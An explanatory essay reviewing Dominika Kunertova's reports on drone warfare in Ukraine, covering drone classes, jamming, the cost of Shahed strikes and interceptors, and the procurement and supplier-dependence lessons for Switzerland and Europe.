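# Dominika Kunertova's reports on drone warfare in Ukraine and its lessons for Switzerland and Europe

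## The author, the reports and the drones they describe

Dominika Kunertova is a political scientist who studies how new technology, especially drones, changes warfare and European defence. Since 2022 she has written a series of reports and articles about the drones that Russia and Ukraine use against each other and what European armed forces could learn from them. The main one is *Learning from the Ukrainian Battlefield* (2024), a research report from the Center for Security Studies (CSS), a security policy institute at ETH Zurich, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology. In these texts, a drone is usually an uncrewed aircraft that a person steers remotely, though Kunertova also counts uncrewed boats and aircraft that fly a preset course.

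Kunertova has a PhD in political science from the Université de Montréal and is a former member of NATO's international staff. At CSS she was a senior researcher in the Global Security Team. She was also a director of Vulnerabilities of the Drone Age, a NATO-sponsored project whose 2022 report she wrote with James Rogers. She had left Zurich by April 2025, when she signed *Embracing Drone Diversity* (Kunertova, 2025), a paper for King's College London, as an independent research scientist. The page *Dominika Kunertova* from Harvard's Belfer Center lists her as a research fellow in its International Security Program for 2025–2026. The Peace Research Center Prague, where she is an affiliate researcher, also lists a nonresident fellowship at the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington. Two NATO grant programmes have supported her work on drones and artificial intelligence, which is relevant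 because much of her advice is for NATO members.

When Kunertova began writing about Ukraine, the words "armed drone" still brought to mind the American Predator and Reaper. The United States had flown these large aircraft for two decades against suspected terrorists in countries such as Afghanistan, Pakistan and Somalia, where nobody could seriously challenge its control of the air. European governments bought drones for similar campaigns, and some, above all Germany's, argued for years about whether to arm them. In 2020 Azerbaijan used much cheaper Turkish drones to destroy Armenian tanks, and by then militias and criminal groups were flying hobby drones. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, both sides used all these kinds of drone in unprecedented numbers.

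### The writings in order

Six texts carry the argument.

- 2022: Kunertova, in *The Ukraine Drone Effect on European Militaries*, addressed European governments and armed forces. Her thesis was that they had spent two decades buying drones for yesterday's conflicts and now needed many kinds of drone, plus affordable defences against them. CSS published the piece as number 15 in volume 10 of its Policy Perspectives series.
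- 2023: Kunertova, in *The War in Ukraine Shows the Game-Changing Effect of Drones...*, wrote for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a journal with readers well outside universities. Some drones extend air power and others are a form of ammunition, she argued, so nobody can judge their effect without first saying which is meant.
- 2023: "Drones Have Boots" appeared in Contemporary Security Policy, an academic journal for scholars of the field. Kunertova later cited it for the point that drone warfare has become less remote and less dependent on high-end technology.
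- August 2024: the CSS report, whose mix of technology, doctrine and policy suits defence planners and the politicians who fund them. Drones will shape future wars, on its account, but will not win them, and skilled people matter as much as the machines.
- April 2025: the King's College paper, number 29 from the university's Freeman Air and Space Institute, which writes for scholars, policymakers and the people who draft military doctrine. Western forces, in Kunertova's view, should stop putting limited money into "a few exquisite uncrewed platforms" and practise what she calls drone diversity, which means holding many kinds of drone, each for its own military task.
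- 2025: Kunertova (2025), in *Learning the Right Lessons*, wrote nine pages for the Ukrainian Analytical Digest, a peer-reviewed periodical for specialists on Ukraine. She credited converted hobby drones with more effect for the money, and warned that the way from a new drone to a working capability is harder than "techno-optimists" make out.

Only the 2022 article and the 2024 report are CSS publications. The two 2023 articles appeared in outside journals, although Kunertova was at CSS when she wrote for the Bulletin. The King's College paper continues the work outside CSS. The Digest article is harder to classify, because its catalogue record comes from the University of Bremen's research centre on Eastern Europe but its permanent identifier comes from ETH. Its content is close to that of the 2024 report, and the two abstracts open with the same sentence.

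Switzerland is nearly absent from this list. Only "Military Drone Use: Experiences, Technology and Swiss Options" (title translated) deals with it directly. Kunertova wrote this chapter with two colleagues, Despont and Masuhr, for CSS's 2022 yearbook on Swiss security policy. The King's College paper mentions Switzerland as one of the European countries that bought Israeli drones. In the later texts, Kunertova wrote mostly for Europe or the West as a whole, so Swiss readers have to work out how the advice applies to Switzerland.

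The six texts also draw on one another. In 2025 Kunertova cited her own Bulletin article to support the judgement that the effects of drones are tactical and the claim that futuristic swarms had not proved crucial in Ukraine. Agreement between the texts therefore shows that she held the same view for three years, but adds little independent support for it. The facts in the Bulletin article and the King's College paper come largely from other people's published work: field research by the Royal United Services Institute (a London think tank), daily assessments by the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, and a great deal of journalism. This is normal for policy research on a war in progress, but it means that a price or success rate in these texts is only as reliable as the report Kunertova took it from.

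### The 2024 report

CSS subtitled *Learning from the Ukrainian Battlefield* "Tomorrow's Drone Warfare, Today's Innovation Challenge". The report starts from the premise that Russia's war in Ukraine has become the most important conflict for understanding what drone warfare may look like in future. According to the abstract, it comprehensively analyses "combat-proven practices from the Ukrainian battlefield" and draws nine key takeaways about technology, policy and doctrine (the principles by which an armed force plans to fight).

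The five chapters cover the main opportunities to improve drone capabilities, across the jobs a drone can do and domains of war such as land, air and sea. They also cover the persistent difficulties armed forces face in developing new uncrewed systems, fitting them into existing units and using them in action. Both discussions are meant to keep expectations modest. According to the abstract, drones are no "panacea for achieving strategic victories or winning wars", and human capital is central because drones perform well when skilled specialists work with new supporting technologies.

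In the King's College paper, Kunertova lists three tactical developments in Ukraine and five challenges for Western forces (procurement, integration, operations, air defence, and AI with autonomy). These lists are separate from the nine takeaways.

Kunertova gives an example that suggests caution in drawing general lessons from the war in Ukraine. The Taliban used small drones against the better-equipped Afghan army, then disbanded their drone unit after they took power in 2021. Part of the reason may be that they had become a government, and drones suit insurgents more. Kunertova thinks it probably mattered more that the country is rural and open, and that roadside bombs and suicide attackers remained cheaper. How far the lessons from Ukraine apply elsewhere depends partly on the terrain, the enemy and the other weapons available.

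### Three weight classes

NATO sorts drones by maximum take-off weight, the most an aircraft may weigh at take-off, including fuel and load. Kunertova used this scheme in 2023 to classify the drones used in the war.

Class I covers all drones under 150 kg, from those that fit in a backpack to those resembling a large model aeroplane. The standard example is the Mavic, a four-rotor camera drone that the Chinese company DJI makes for consumers. Most Class I drones carry less than 10 kg, and they cost hundreds or thousands of dollars, while large drones cost millions. Civilians on both sides supplied their armies with many of them through crowdfunding and gifts nicknamed "dronations". They have shorter range and less endurance than military models, and an enemy can interfere with their signals more easily.

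Class II drones, which NATO calls tactical, weigh between 150 and 600 kg. Israel's Hermes 450, at roughly 550 kg, is one. Kunertova writes little about this class because the war in Ukraine has mostly involved drones from the other two.

Class III drones weigh more than 600 kg. The best known in Ukraine is the Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish drone the size of a small aeroplane. It can strike at a range of 300 km, fly at an altitude of 7 km and return to base. Each one costs about $2 million. Ukraine had bought up to two dozen before the invasion, and they became so famous in the first weeks that people wrote songs about them. The class also includes the American Reaper, which can stay in the air for up to 40 hours, and the Hermes 900, the Israeli model that Switzerland chose.

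Weight gives a fair idea of who operates a drone, since infantry can carry a Mavic and a TB2 needs an airfield, but it is a poor measure of danger. Export controls have the same problem. The restrictions Kunertova describes under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among supplier states, apply to drones that can carry at least 500 kg of explosives at least 300 km. Most of the armed drones in Ukraine fall below that threshold.

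### One-way drones

A loitering munition is a drone that can wait over an area until a target appears, then fly into the target and explode. Kunertova places it between a drone and a missile, and suggests thinking of it as disposable ammunition. The types that Russia and Ukraine used near the front in the first year, including the Russian Lancet and the American Switchblade 300, carried less than 4 kg and had a range of at most 30 km.

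The Iranian Shahed-136, which Russia began to fire at Ukraine in September 2022, is a much larger weapon. It carries about 50 kg of explosives over 2,000 km. Kunertova put its price at roughly $20,000, compared with $1 million for a standard cruise missile. She classified it as a loitering munition in 2023 and again in 2025. In a note to the 2023 article, she acknowledges that some analysts disagree because the Shahed does not loiter in search of a target. They consider it more like a slow cruise missile with a propeller. Their objection is reasonable, and it affects how to read her texts, because "loitering munitions" may refer to small weapons that soldiers aim at vehicles a few kilometres away or to long-range weapons that Russia sends against power stations. The term "one-way attack drone", which Kunertova also uses, covers both.

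FPV ("first-person view") drones are the newest of these types. The pilot steers while wearing goggles that show live video from the drone's camera. Hobbyists developed these drones for racing, so they are fast and agile. Kunertova describes the wartime version as a homemade loitering munition that volunteers and workshops assemble from commercial parts for less than $500, whereas a military-grade equivalent typically costs thousands. In Ukraine, FPV drones are mostly single-use weapons against vehicles and trenches, and the pilot can be well out of sight of the target.

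The way each text treats the FPV drone also indicates when it was written. In early 2023 Kunertova sorted the war's drones into small, large and loitering, and the small ones were used mainly for scouting and sometimes to drop a grenade. Two years later the FPV drone had a central place in her account, and she was weighing suggestions that it might replace artillery. Her broad conclusions changed much less over this period than the drones did.

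### Jamming and control of the air

Most of these drones depend on radio. The pilot sends commands and receives pictures over a radio link, and the drone often finds its position from satellite signals. Electronic warfare tries to break or falsify these connections. Jamming blocks a signal with noise, so that the drone loses contact with its pilot or can't determine its position. Spoofing sends the drone a false signal, so that it misjudges where it is. Both cost far less per drone than a missile, which is why NATO members promised Ukraine hundreds of jammers in October 2022. But Kunertova puts a jammer's radius at up to 10 km, so covering a whole front would take an enormous number of them. A jammer also blocks only some frequencies, and it does little against a drone that can navigate without a link.

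Much of Kunertova's reasoning depends on air superiority, which one side has when its aircraft can fly without serious interference from the other. Her test case is the TB2 drone. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, it looked like a weapon that could decide a conflict, but Azerbaijan had won air superiority early, and its drones stayed beyond the reach of Armenia's short- and medium-range air defences. Neither side controlled the sky over Ukraine. Because the TB2 is large and fairly easy to hit, it soon became too expensive to risk there, and Ukraine cut its use back to short reconnaissance flights.

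Small drones fly lower, in a layer that Kunertova calls the air littoral, a term she takes from the American analysts Maximilian Bremer and Kelly Grieco. It is the airspace just above ground forces and below the height at which bombers operate, named by analogy with the shallow water of a coastal zone. Kunertova puts its ceiling at 3 km in the 2022 article and the Bulletin article, and at about 5 km in the King's College paper. A TB2, which operates at 7 km, flies above the layer by either figure. A Mavic or an FPV drone spends its whole flight inside it, where an army can fly hundreds of aircraft over the enemy's trenches even without any control of the higher sky.

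## What drones changed in the war, and what they did not

Journalists have called drones a game changer each time a new type has appeared over Ukraine. In the Bulletin article, Kunertova replied that the effect "depends on how one defines the game". Her argument has four premises:

- A drone acts either as air power, like an aircraft that watches or strikes and then comes back, or as ammunition.
- Large drones do the work of air power, and they fail where neither side has air superiority.
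- Small drones change the fighting in the air littoral, mainly because they find targets.
- No drone can take territory.

Kunertova concludes that drones have a large but tactical effect, changing how troops fight without deciding who wins the war. Armed forces should therefore hold many kinds of drone and expect none of them to bring victory. But calling drones tactical because they cannot take territory assumes that a weapon has to take ground to affect the outcome of a war. A naval blockade takes no ground, and few people would call it merely tactical. Much of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears on this assumption.

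### Air power or ammunition

Drones used as aircraft and drones used as ammunition are judged by different standards. An air force judges an aircraft by what it achieves over many flights, so a $2 million TB2 that crashes on its third flight is a failure. An artillery officer expects to use up every shell and asks what it cost to hit each target. By that standard, a $500 FPV drone that explodes on its first flight has succeeded if it hit something worth more.

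Small scouting drones don't fit well into either category, although Kunertova considers scouting the most consequential thing small drones do. A Mavic that finds a target for a howitzer delivers no explosive, and its crew hopes to fly it again. It is valuable because it makes the howitzer more effective. By 2025 Kunertova had noticed this difficulty, and wrote that the line between armed and unarmed drones had become less clear in Ukraine.

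### Large drones need a weak air defence

Early in the war, Ukraine's TB2 drones halted Russian convoys and struck an oil depot at Bryansk, inside Russia. In April 2022 they distracted the air defences of the cruiser *Moskva* while Ukrainian anti-ship missiles sank it. But Meduza (2025), a Russian news outlet in exile, reported that Ukraine lost almost all of its TB2s within months because of Russia's dense medium-range air defences. By 2024 the TB2 was no longer important, according to *Drones in Ukraine*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations.

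This supports Kunertova's premise, with one correction. The TB2 was most effective in the first weeks, when neither side had air superiority either. A working air defence ended its success, and air defences can wear out. In *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia*, a May 2026 analysis in the Kyiv Independent, the investigator Kyle Glen said Ukraine had attacked nearly 80 Russian air defence and electronic warfare systems in March and April. Each loss makes the next raid easier, and Glen saw a danger of "cascading failure". If that happened, larger drones might become useful near the front again.

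Large surveillance drones remained useful far from the front. NATO's fly from Sicily and can watch the Baltic or Black Sea on flights of up to 30 hours. Kunertova reports that demand for their data has soared since the invasion. ECFR warns that concluding from Ukraine that small, cheap drones have beaten large, sophisticated ones could be a "dangerous miscalculation".

### What small drones do in the air littoral

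Kunertova's best evidence for the effect of small drones concerns artillery. She cites field research by the Royal United Services Institute, which found that drones had cut the time between finding a target and firing on it from about half an hour to between three and five minutes. A drone crew sees the target, passes on its position and watches where the shells land, so the gunners can correct their aim at once and waste fewer shells. A truck that stops for ten minutes is no longer fairly safe from artillery. Kunertova calls this change evolutionary, because drones were already guiding artillery fire in the 1960s, though on a much smaller scale.

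FPV drones took over part of the artillery's work. A $500 drone is cheaper than a basic American mortar round, which costs about $600, and more accurate. Intense jamming can reduce the drones' hit rate to between 30 and 50 per cent, but the resulting cost of $1,000 to $1,700 per hit is still low if the target is a vehicle.

In 2025 Kunertova wrote that forces "occupy rather than control airspace". Both armies fill the sky at low altitude with sensors, decoys and explosives, and neither can keep the other out. Within 15 km of the front, vehicle movement is difficult to impossible and infantry have to walk 10 to 15 km to their positions, according to *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. The paper draws on a visit in October 2025.

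Small explosive drones cause around 80% of battlefield casualties, according to the Kyiv Independent. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's drone revolution is forcing Europe to rethink the economics of war* gives the same share for Russian losses by 2025. Both outlets are Ukrainian, and UNITED24 has state backing, so the exact number deserves some caution. Even a much lower share would make one of Kunertova's early arguments outdated. In 2023 she cited the number of soldiers dying in firefights as proof that combat between humans was still central.

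### What it costs to get a Shahed through

The 2023 article contains the figures for a simple calculation. Suppose that Russia launches 100 Shaheds at $20,000 each, for a total of $2 million. Ukraine stops 80 of them, in line with the interception rate Kunertova cites, and 20 arrive. Each arrival has cost Russia $100,000, compared with $1 million for one cruise missile. The general formula is:

cost per arrival = price of one drone ÷ share of drones that get through

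At $20,000 per drone, getting one through would cost as much as a missile that always got through only if Ukraine stopped 98% of the drones.

The comparison leaves out payload, among other things. A Shahed carries about 50 kg of explosives, so Russia pays $2,000 for each kilogram that arrives. A $1 million missile with a 500 kg warhead would deliver explosives at the same price. Cruise missiles commonly carry several hundred kilograms, so most of the Shahed's price advantage disappears when cost is measured per kilogram.

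Ukraine also shoots down missiles. If it stopped half of the cruise missiles, each one that got through would cost $2 million, and the Shahed would again look like better value for money. Ballistic missiles are much harder to stop. Ukraine intercepted 26 ballistic and hypersonic missiles between September and late November 2026, 8% of the total, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026).

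Finally, the calculation leaves out what Ukraine spends on stopping the drones. A Shahed that destroys nothing may still pay for itself if Ukraine uses up a scarce and much more expensive missile on it, and Kunertova thinks Russia launches Shaheds partly to make this happen. According to the journal article *Russia's Changes in the Conduct of War Based on Lessons from Ukraine*, Russia adopted the Shahed because its own missile stocks had run down. The alternative to 20 Shaheds arriving may therefore have been no strike at all, rather than the two cruise missiles that $2 million would buy.

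Since then the price and the interception rate have both risen. The most basic Shahed-type drone costs at least $35,000, according to the Kyiv Independent. In the raid of 13 and 14 May 2026, Russia launched 1,567 drones and Ukraine stopped 1,473, or 94%. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reported separate interception rates for the faster, jet-powered version and for Russia's other long-range drones in the week of 22 to 28 November.

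| Attacks | Share stopped | Launches per arrival | Cost per arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2022, at $20,000 each | 80% | 5 | $100,000 |
| Raid of 13–14 May 2026, at $35,000 each | 94% | 17 | about $580,000 |
| 22–28 November 2026, drones other than jet Shaheds, at $35,000 each | 91% | 11 | about $390,000 |
| 22–28 November 2026, jet Shaheds | 77% | 4.4 | 4.4 times the unknown price |

These figures are rough because the rates come from the Ukrainian military, and a drone that escapes the defences may still miss its target. The raid in May and the "other drones" in November included types besides the Shahed. Some were decoys, which presumably cost less, so the true cost per arrival may be lower. On these figures, each arrival still costs less than a $1 million missile, but the advantage has shrunk from tenfold to between about 1.7 and 2.6 times.

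The last row helps to explain Russia's switch to jets, which made up almost 60% of that week's launches according to h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). A jet Shahed could cost two and a half times as much as an ordinary one without raising the cost per drone that gets through. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reported that Ukraine's results against the jets had been improving by October, although disruptions to the Starlink satellite network threatened this progress.

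A high interception rate is also a poor measure of the damage. In October 2022, only a fifth of the Shaheds got through, but together with cruise missiles they destroyed a third of Ukraine's electrical grid within one week and left four million people without power.

### Why defence costs more than attack

Because an attacker can choose where to strike, the defender has to protect every place worth striking. Finding the drones is also expensive. Many are made of plastic, plywood or cardboard and fly so low that radar barely detects them, and the defender has to tell hostile drones from friendly ones and real weapons from decoys. In January 2024 a militia's drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. The base's air defenders either mistook it for a friendly aircraft or hesitated because an American drone was returning at the same time.

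Kunertova wrote in 2025 that "the cost ratio strongly favours the offence", referring to defenders who fire missiles worth millions of dollars at drones worth a few hundred.

Kunertova's cost ratio no longer holds for ordinary Shaheds wherever Ukraine has enough cheap interceptor drones in the right place. Ukraine's Sting interceptor costs about $2,300, according to the Kyiv Independent, and brought down more than 300 drones in the May raid. Ukraine could use 15 Stings on each Shahed and still spend slightly less on interceptors than Russia spent on the Shahed. This comparison leaves out the cost of radars, crews and communications, and Stings cannot stop ballistic missiles.

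Kunertova recommends a layered defence, which combines several ways of stopping a drone. She describes an American plan for overseas bases in which an outer ring of electronic warfare misleads incoming drones, microwave weapons closer in burn out their electronics, and small missiles or machine guns target the rest. If each layer stopped half of the drones that reached it, then out of 100 drones, 50 would pass the outer ring, 25 would pass the microwaves, and 12 or 13 would pass the last layer. The defenders would save their most expensive shots for the 25 drones that reached the last layer.

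The calculation holds only if the layers of defence have different weaknesses. Jamming doesn't affect a drone that needs no radio link, but a machine gun can still hit it. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day* describes how Ukraine now combines airborne and ground radars, other sensors, software, fighter aircraft and interceptors. Troops on the move can't carry all of this. Kunertova expects them to rely on hand-held devices, nets, camouflage, decoys and spreading out.

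### Is the effect only tactical?

Early in 2024, Kunertova's view was close to that of other Western analysts. *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, concluded that drones had transformed the battlefield, but gradually. In the 2025 King's College paper, Kunertova still called the effects of drones "tactical rather than radical".

The contrast between tactics, which concern single fights, and strategy, which concerns the war as a whole, leaves out the operational level of campaigns, supply and movement behind the front. Drones have had much of their new effect at this level. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (August 2025) reported that Russian drones were helping Russian troops advance on key towns. Battlefield air interdiction means using air power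 against targets just behind the front, such as supply traffic, to influence the fighting soon afterwards. According to the report, neither side had managed this for three years with either crewed aircraft or drones, but Russia was now achieving part of the effect with drones, many of them single-use. This also weakens the division between air power and ammunition, since disposable weapons were doing the work of aircraft.

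Ukraine did the same on a larger scale in 2026, striking depots, command posts and air defences between 20 and 200 km behind the front. Dmytro Putiata, a Ukrainian drone operator, told the Kyiv Independent that the Russians had moved their supplies, previously 60 to 80 km behind the front, back to 100 or 120 km, and in some cases into Russia. In *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, a 2025 memo for the Hudson Institute in Washington, Fried also sees more than a "tactical" effect, arguing that drone swarms profoundly disrupt "operational art".

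Drones have had their clearest strategic effect at sea. Although Ukraine no longer has a conventional navy, it has pushed the Russian fleet out of the western Black Sea with cheap naval drones. Fried puts Russian losses at around 20 vessels. Missiles also contributed, as the sinking of the *Moskva* shows. A fleet has to be present to blockade a coast, so the defender achieves its whole purpose by driving the fleet away.

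The strongest argument that drones had a strategic effect on land is based on attrition. Michael Carpenter, a former American ambassador, argued in the Kyiv Independent that Ukraine's innovations in uncrewed defence had cancelled Russia's two great advantages, its larger population and its geographic depth. Ukraine's defence minister reported that 35,203 Russian soldiers were killed or seriously wounded in April 2026, more than Russia could recruit. Russia gained 141 square kilometres that month, which works out to about 250 casualties per square kilometre. The casualty figure is Ukraine's claim about its enemy, and drones did not cause every loss.

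Russia's size no longer protects its industry either. Ukrainian drones hit an oil facility 1,500 km from the border, and strikes on oil infrastructure forced Russia to cut production by 300,000 to 400,000 barrels a day in April. Donald Trump asked Ukraine in September and again in October to stop attacking refineries, according to Hill's *Ukraine Update* of 30 November 2026. Hill expects fuel shortages to weaken the Russian army enough for Ukraine to regain ground. A week earlier, *Ukraine Update* (Hill, 2026) described how Ukraine used waves of drones and missiles to bring down a road span of the Kerch bridge, which links Crimea to Russia.

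Kunertova accepts that drones can slow an offensive, but writes that they "cannot reclaim lost territory". Ukraine had been using FPV drones in large numbers since late 2023, yet it lost Vuhledar, Kurakhove and other towns over the following year or so. *Ukraine has changed the math of the war*, an analysis from the Ukrainian outlet Texty, attributes these losses to problems with manpower, command and supply. In May 2026, Meduza's *Panic in the rear* judged that neither side was advancing fast enough to settle the war that year, and cited a Ukrainian corps that believed the Russians had more drones in its sector. Russia's oil revenue was higher than a year earlier despite Ukraine's strikes, because the war in Iran had raised prices.

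The latest fighting follows the same pattern. In *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, Jomini of the West (2026) recorded that Russia had a net loss of territory for the sixth week in a row in the last week of November, and judged that its autumn offensive in the Donbas had very likely run out of strength. Yet Ukraine gained no ground that week. In *Russia steps up fixed-wing drone use near Lyman as ground freezes*, Vivdych (2026) reports that, according to a Ukrainian brigade near Lyman, Russian infantry still try to slip through the drone-covered zone in groups of two to four.

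Drones help other forces advance. Kunertova notes that Ukraine used them with jammers to enter Russian territory, and RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* describes new ways of combining them with assault troops. So her claim that drones alone do not win wars has held up, but "tactical" is now too narrow a word for what they do. The value of denial depends on what a country is fighting for. Stopping the Russians is only part of Ukraine's task because it also wants its land back, whereas denial would be the whole strategic aim for a state that only wants to keep an invader out.

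### Shell shortages and drone diversity

Ukraine turned to FPV drones on a mass scale out of necessity, when it ran short of artillery shells in late 2023. *Game of drones* (2025), a commentary from the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw, describes drones as Kyiv's way to offset Russia's superiority in artillery. ECFR points out that a proper anti-tank weapon is usually better against a tank than an FPV drone, though the drone is a good second choice when the weapon isn't available. In *Is Ukraine the future of war?* (2026), the anthropologist Fedirko concludes from interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and support staff that drones are a response to scarcity, first of shells and then of people. Countries that copy them as the technology of the future would be importing what Fedirko calls "an austerity technology".

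A well-supplied army might therefore need fewer FPV drones than Ukraine does. But scarcity can't fully explain the reliance on drones, because Russia has more artillery and soldiers than Ukraine and has also come to rely on them. Shortages help to explain why Ukraine adopted drones so quickly. The drones' accuracy and low price are reasons to keep them even when shells are plentiful.

Kunertova also argues for a diverse drone fleet rather than a copy of Ukraine's stock, because different drones do different jobs and have different weaknesses. Air defence missiles drove out the TB2, jamming makes many FPV drones miss, and cheap interceptors shot down around 30% of Russia's attack drones in the May raid, by a Ukrainian official's count. Her argument holds whether the effect of drones is tactical or strategic. An army with only one kind of drone could lose its whole capability to one good countermeasure,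 while a mix of drones forces the enemy to pay for every layer of defence. Numbers alone are no substitute for variety, and in 2025 Kunertova warned that filling the sky with cheap quadcopters was "not a viable winning strategy". In her account drones supplement long-range missiles and crewed aircraft but cannot replace them, so an army has to pay for a diverse fleet on top of those weapons.

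## Why armed forces find the lessons hard to adopt

An army that accepts the case for drone diversity still has to buy the drones, connect them to the rest of its equipment and find people who can fly them. This is the "innovation challenge" in the subtitle of *Learning from the Ukrainian Battlefield*. Kunertova makes the detailed argument in the King's College paper, where she observes that Western forces now want drones "cheap, fast, and many", and that these aims are hard to achieve together. Cheap drones use consumer parts, which cope badly with frost and jamming. Buying quickly leaves less time for testing. A large order can tie an army to one design while the enemy learns how to defeat it.

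Ukraine has come close to managing all three, but with drawbacks. In *User Innovation in Military Drone Development*, a working paper for a Swedish government agency, Berthelsen and Hartmann (2026) doubt that countries whose survival is not at stake would accept the same drawbacks.

### Software that lasts two weeks

According to the King's College paper, the software in Ukrainian drones works for about two weeks before Russia adapts its countermeasures. Western defence ministries can take over a year to adopt a software update. Innovation agencies, which some governments have set up to bring commercial technology into the armed forces, can cut the delay to three months. At a two-week pace, Russia would adapt about six times in three months and 26 times in a year, so even the faster update would be long out of date when it arrived.

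Kunertova took these figures from one article in an American trade magazine, and they are best read as orders of magnitude. Kyiv School of Economics' *From the Battlefield to the Future of Warfare* (2025) similarly reports that developing and testing a new system in Ukraine takes a few weeks.

In peacetime no enemy is adapting to an army's drones every fortnight, so slow updates do little harm until a war starts. But an army that stockpiles drones and then needs a year to change their software may enter the war with weapons that the enemy already knows how to stop. The King's College paper therefore recommends buying inexpensive, disposable hardware and spending more on software research. It also recommends flexible contracts and budgets, and some freedom for commanders to buy equipment themselves.

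Any drone an army buys today will soon be out of date, which gives it a reason to wait for the technology to settle. In *Drohnenkriegsführung im Ukrainekrieg*, a later CSS analysis, Capaul suggests building capacity early and improving it step by step instead of trying to leapfrog to a later generation. This seems right if what armies lack is the ability to keep changing their drones, because they can only acquire that by practising.

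### Good prototypes that never reach the troops

Defence officials call the gap between a promising prototype and a product that soldiers receive the "Valley of Death". Kunertova blames this gap on bureaucratic and cultural barriers and advises governments to work through agencies that can deal with firms outside the traditional arms industry.

Ukraine narrows the gap by having soldiers and manufacturers work closely together. Berthelsen and Hartmann found that front-line soldiers modify drones, invent uses for them and share the results with firms. The firms place staff in drone units, train pilots and hire former soldiers, so they know that troops want a product before they mass-produce it. The study relies on press coverage and published reports from a country at war, which probably favour successes.

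Russia has found another way to take drones from prototype to large-scale production. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes how volunteers and civilian engineers try out designs at "garage" level, and the state pays to standardise and mass-produce the ones that work in combat. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told The Strategist, an Australian security policy site, that "the real competition today is in scaling", meaning the ability to produce more.

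Both countries learn from combat which drones work, but a peacetime ministry has to rely on trials and exercises, where a drone may do well because nobody is seriously trying to bring it down. Berthelsen and Hartmann suggest giving soldiers more technical training, workshops close to their units and permission to experiment. They warn that this freedom also creates a risk of corruption, because commanders with money to spend work closely with the firms that want to sell to them.

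### Buying too fast

Haste also causes problems. Kunertova writes in the King's College paper that firms dependent on venture capital are under pressure to sell early, so they may skip rigorous testing and deliver unsafe or ineffective systems. Governments should therefore be able to recognise dishonest marketing and speed up procurement without giving up oversight.

In the first year of the war, uncoordinated buying made it hard for Ukrainian soldiers to connect commercial drones to military systems. A lack of government support also discouraged them from using volunteer-made systems more widely. NATO exercises have shown that allies struggle to standardise hands-on training because they own so many different drones.

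This complicates Kunertova's own advice, since drone diversity means more models to connect, repair and train people to use. Ukraine has responded by using many types of drones with shared software. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 CSIS paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, says around 400 types are in Ukrainian service. Delta, a program that volunteers started in 2016 as a digital map, combines the drones' data and tracks where each drone is and whose it is.

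The United States has a worse version of the same problem, despite having far more money. In 2023 the Pentagon started Replicator, a programme to field thousands of disposable autonomous drones within two years. Its successor, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, began with $225 million, and the budget request for 2027 was roughly $54 billion. Yet each American service is building its own software to connect its forces, and each manufacturer supplies a control system for its own drones. Bondar and Mande call buying drones "the easy part" and recommend one shared system that accepts approved drones from any manufacturer.

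Security checks also raise the price. The King's College paper advises armies to buy commercial drones only from verified suppliers. The United States banned military purchases of Chinese drones in 2018 and now keeps a list of commercial models that have passed cybersecurity and airworthiness checks. These models usually cost more than ordinary civilian drones. Kasapoğlu points out in *Ukraine's Drone War* that Ukraine's production still depends heavily on Chinese components. An army that excludes these components should therefore expect to pay more for its drones than Ukraine does.

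### Suppliers who can refuse

Private companies provide much of what makes a drone useful in Ukraine, including satellite images, cloud computing and internet connections. In the King's College paper, Kunertova worries most about companies that keep control of a service after an army comes to depend on it. Thousands of terminals for SpaceX's Starlink network connected Ukrainian troops and helped them guide drone strikes, but the company's leadership did not allow Ukraine to use the network over Crimea. Several NATO members also had to pay so that Ukraine could keep the service.

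The refusal mattered because Ukraine's naval drones depended on satellite links. Kasapoğlu judges that communications were more decisive than the boats themselves, since they let operators on shore steer all the way to the target. A company could therefore limit where Ukraine used one of its most successful weapons. Companies can also use this kind of control to help, as Google did when it switched off live traffic information in its maps after realising that the data could reveal Ukrainian positions.

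Kunertova recommends a clear chain of command that keeps providers from interfering in operations, rules for protecting company staff who support military operations, and controls on sales of sensitive technology. The first is hard to enforce against a sole supplier, because the army has no alternative. CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington, reports that dependence on a single provider has pushed Ukraine towards a mix of satellite services. Bondar and Mande go further. They want private firms to develop the software that directs a drone force but the state to own it, so that no chief executive can decide how an army uses it.

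### What a hit costs under jamming

The three aims conflict most clearly when an army tries to protect its drones. Kunertova notes in the King's College paper that anti-jamming equipment can add thousands of dollars to the price of a single drone.

An ordinary $500 FPV drone that hits 30% of the time under jamming costs about $1,667 per hit. If a protected version cost $2,500, a figure chosen only for illustration, each hit would cost $2,500 even if the drone never missed. At that price, the army would do better to keep buying the cheap drones and accept that most will miss.

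The result depends heavily on the hit rate. A drone that costs five times as much as a cheaper one has to hit five times as often to match its cost per hit, which is possible only if the cheaper one hits no more than 20% of the time.

| Hit rate of the $500 drone | Its cost per hit | Hit rate a $2,500 drone needs to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1,000 | impossible |
| 30% | $1,667 | impossible |
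| 20% | $2,500 | 100% |
| 15% | $3,333 | 75% |
| 10% | $5,000 | 50% |

The lower rows are realistic, since CSIS's 2025 study *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* puts the success rate of ordinary drones at around 10 to 20 per cent. The study is based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers.

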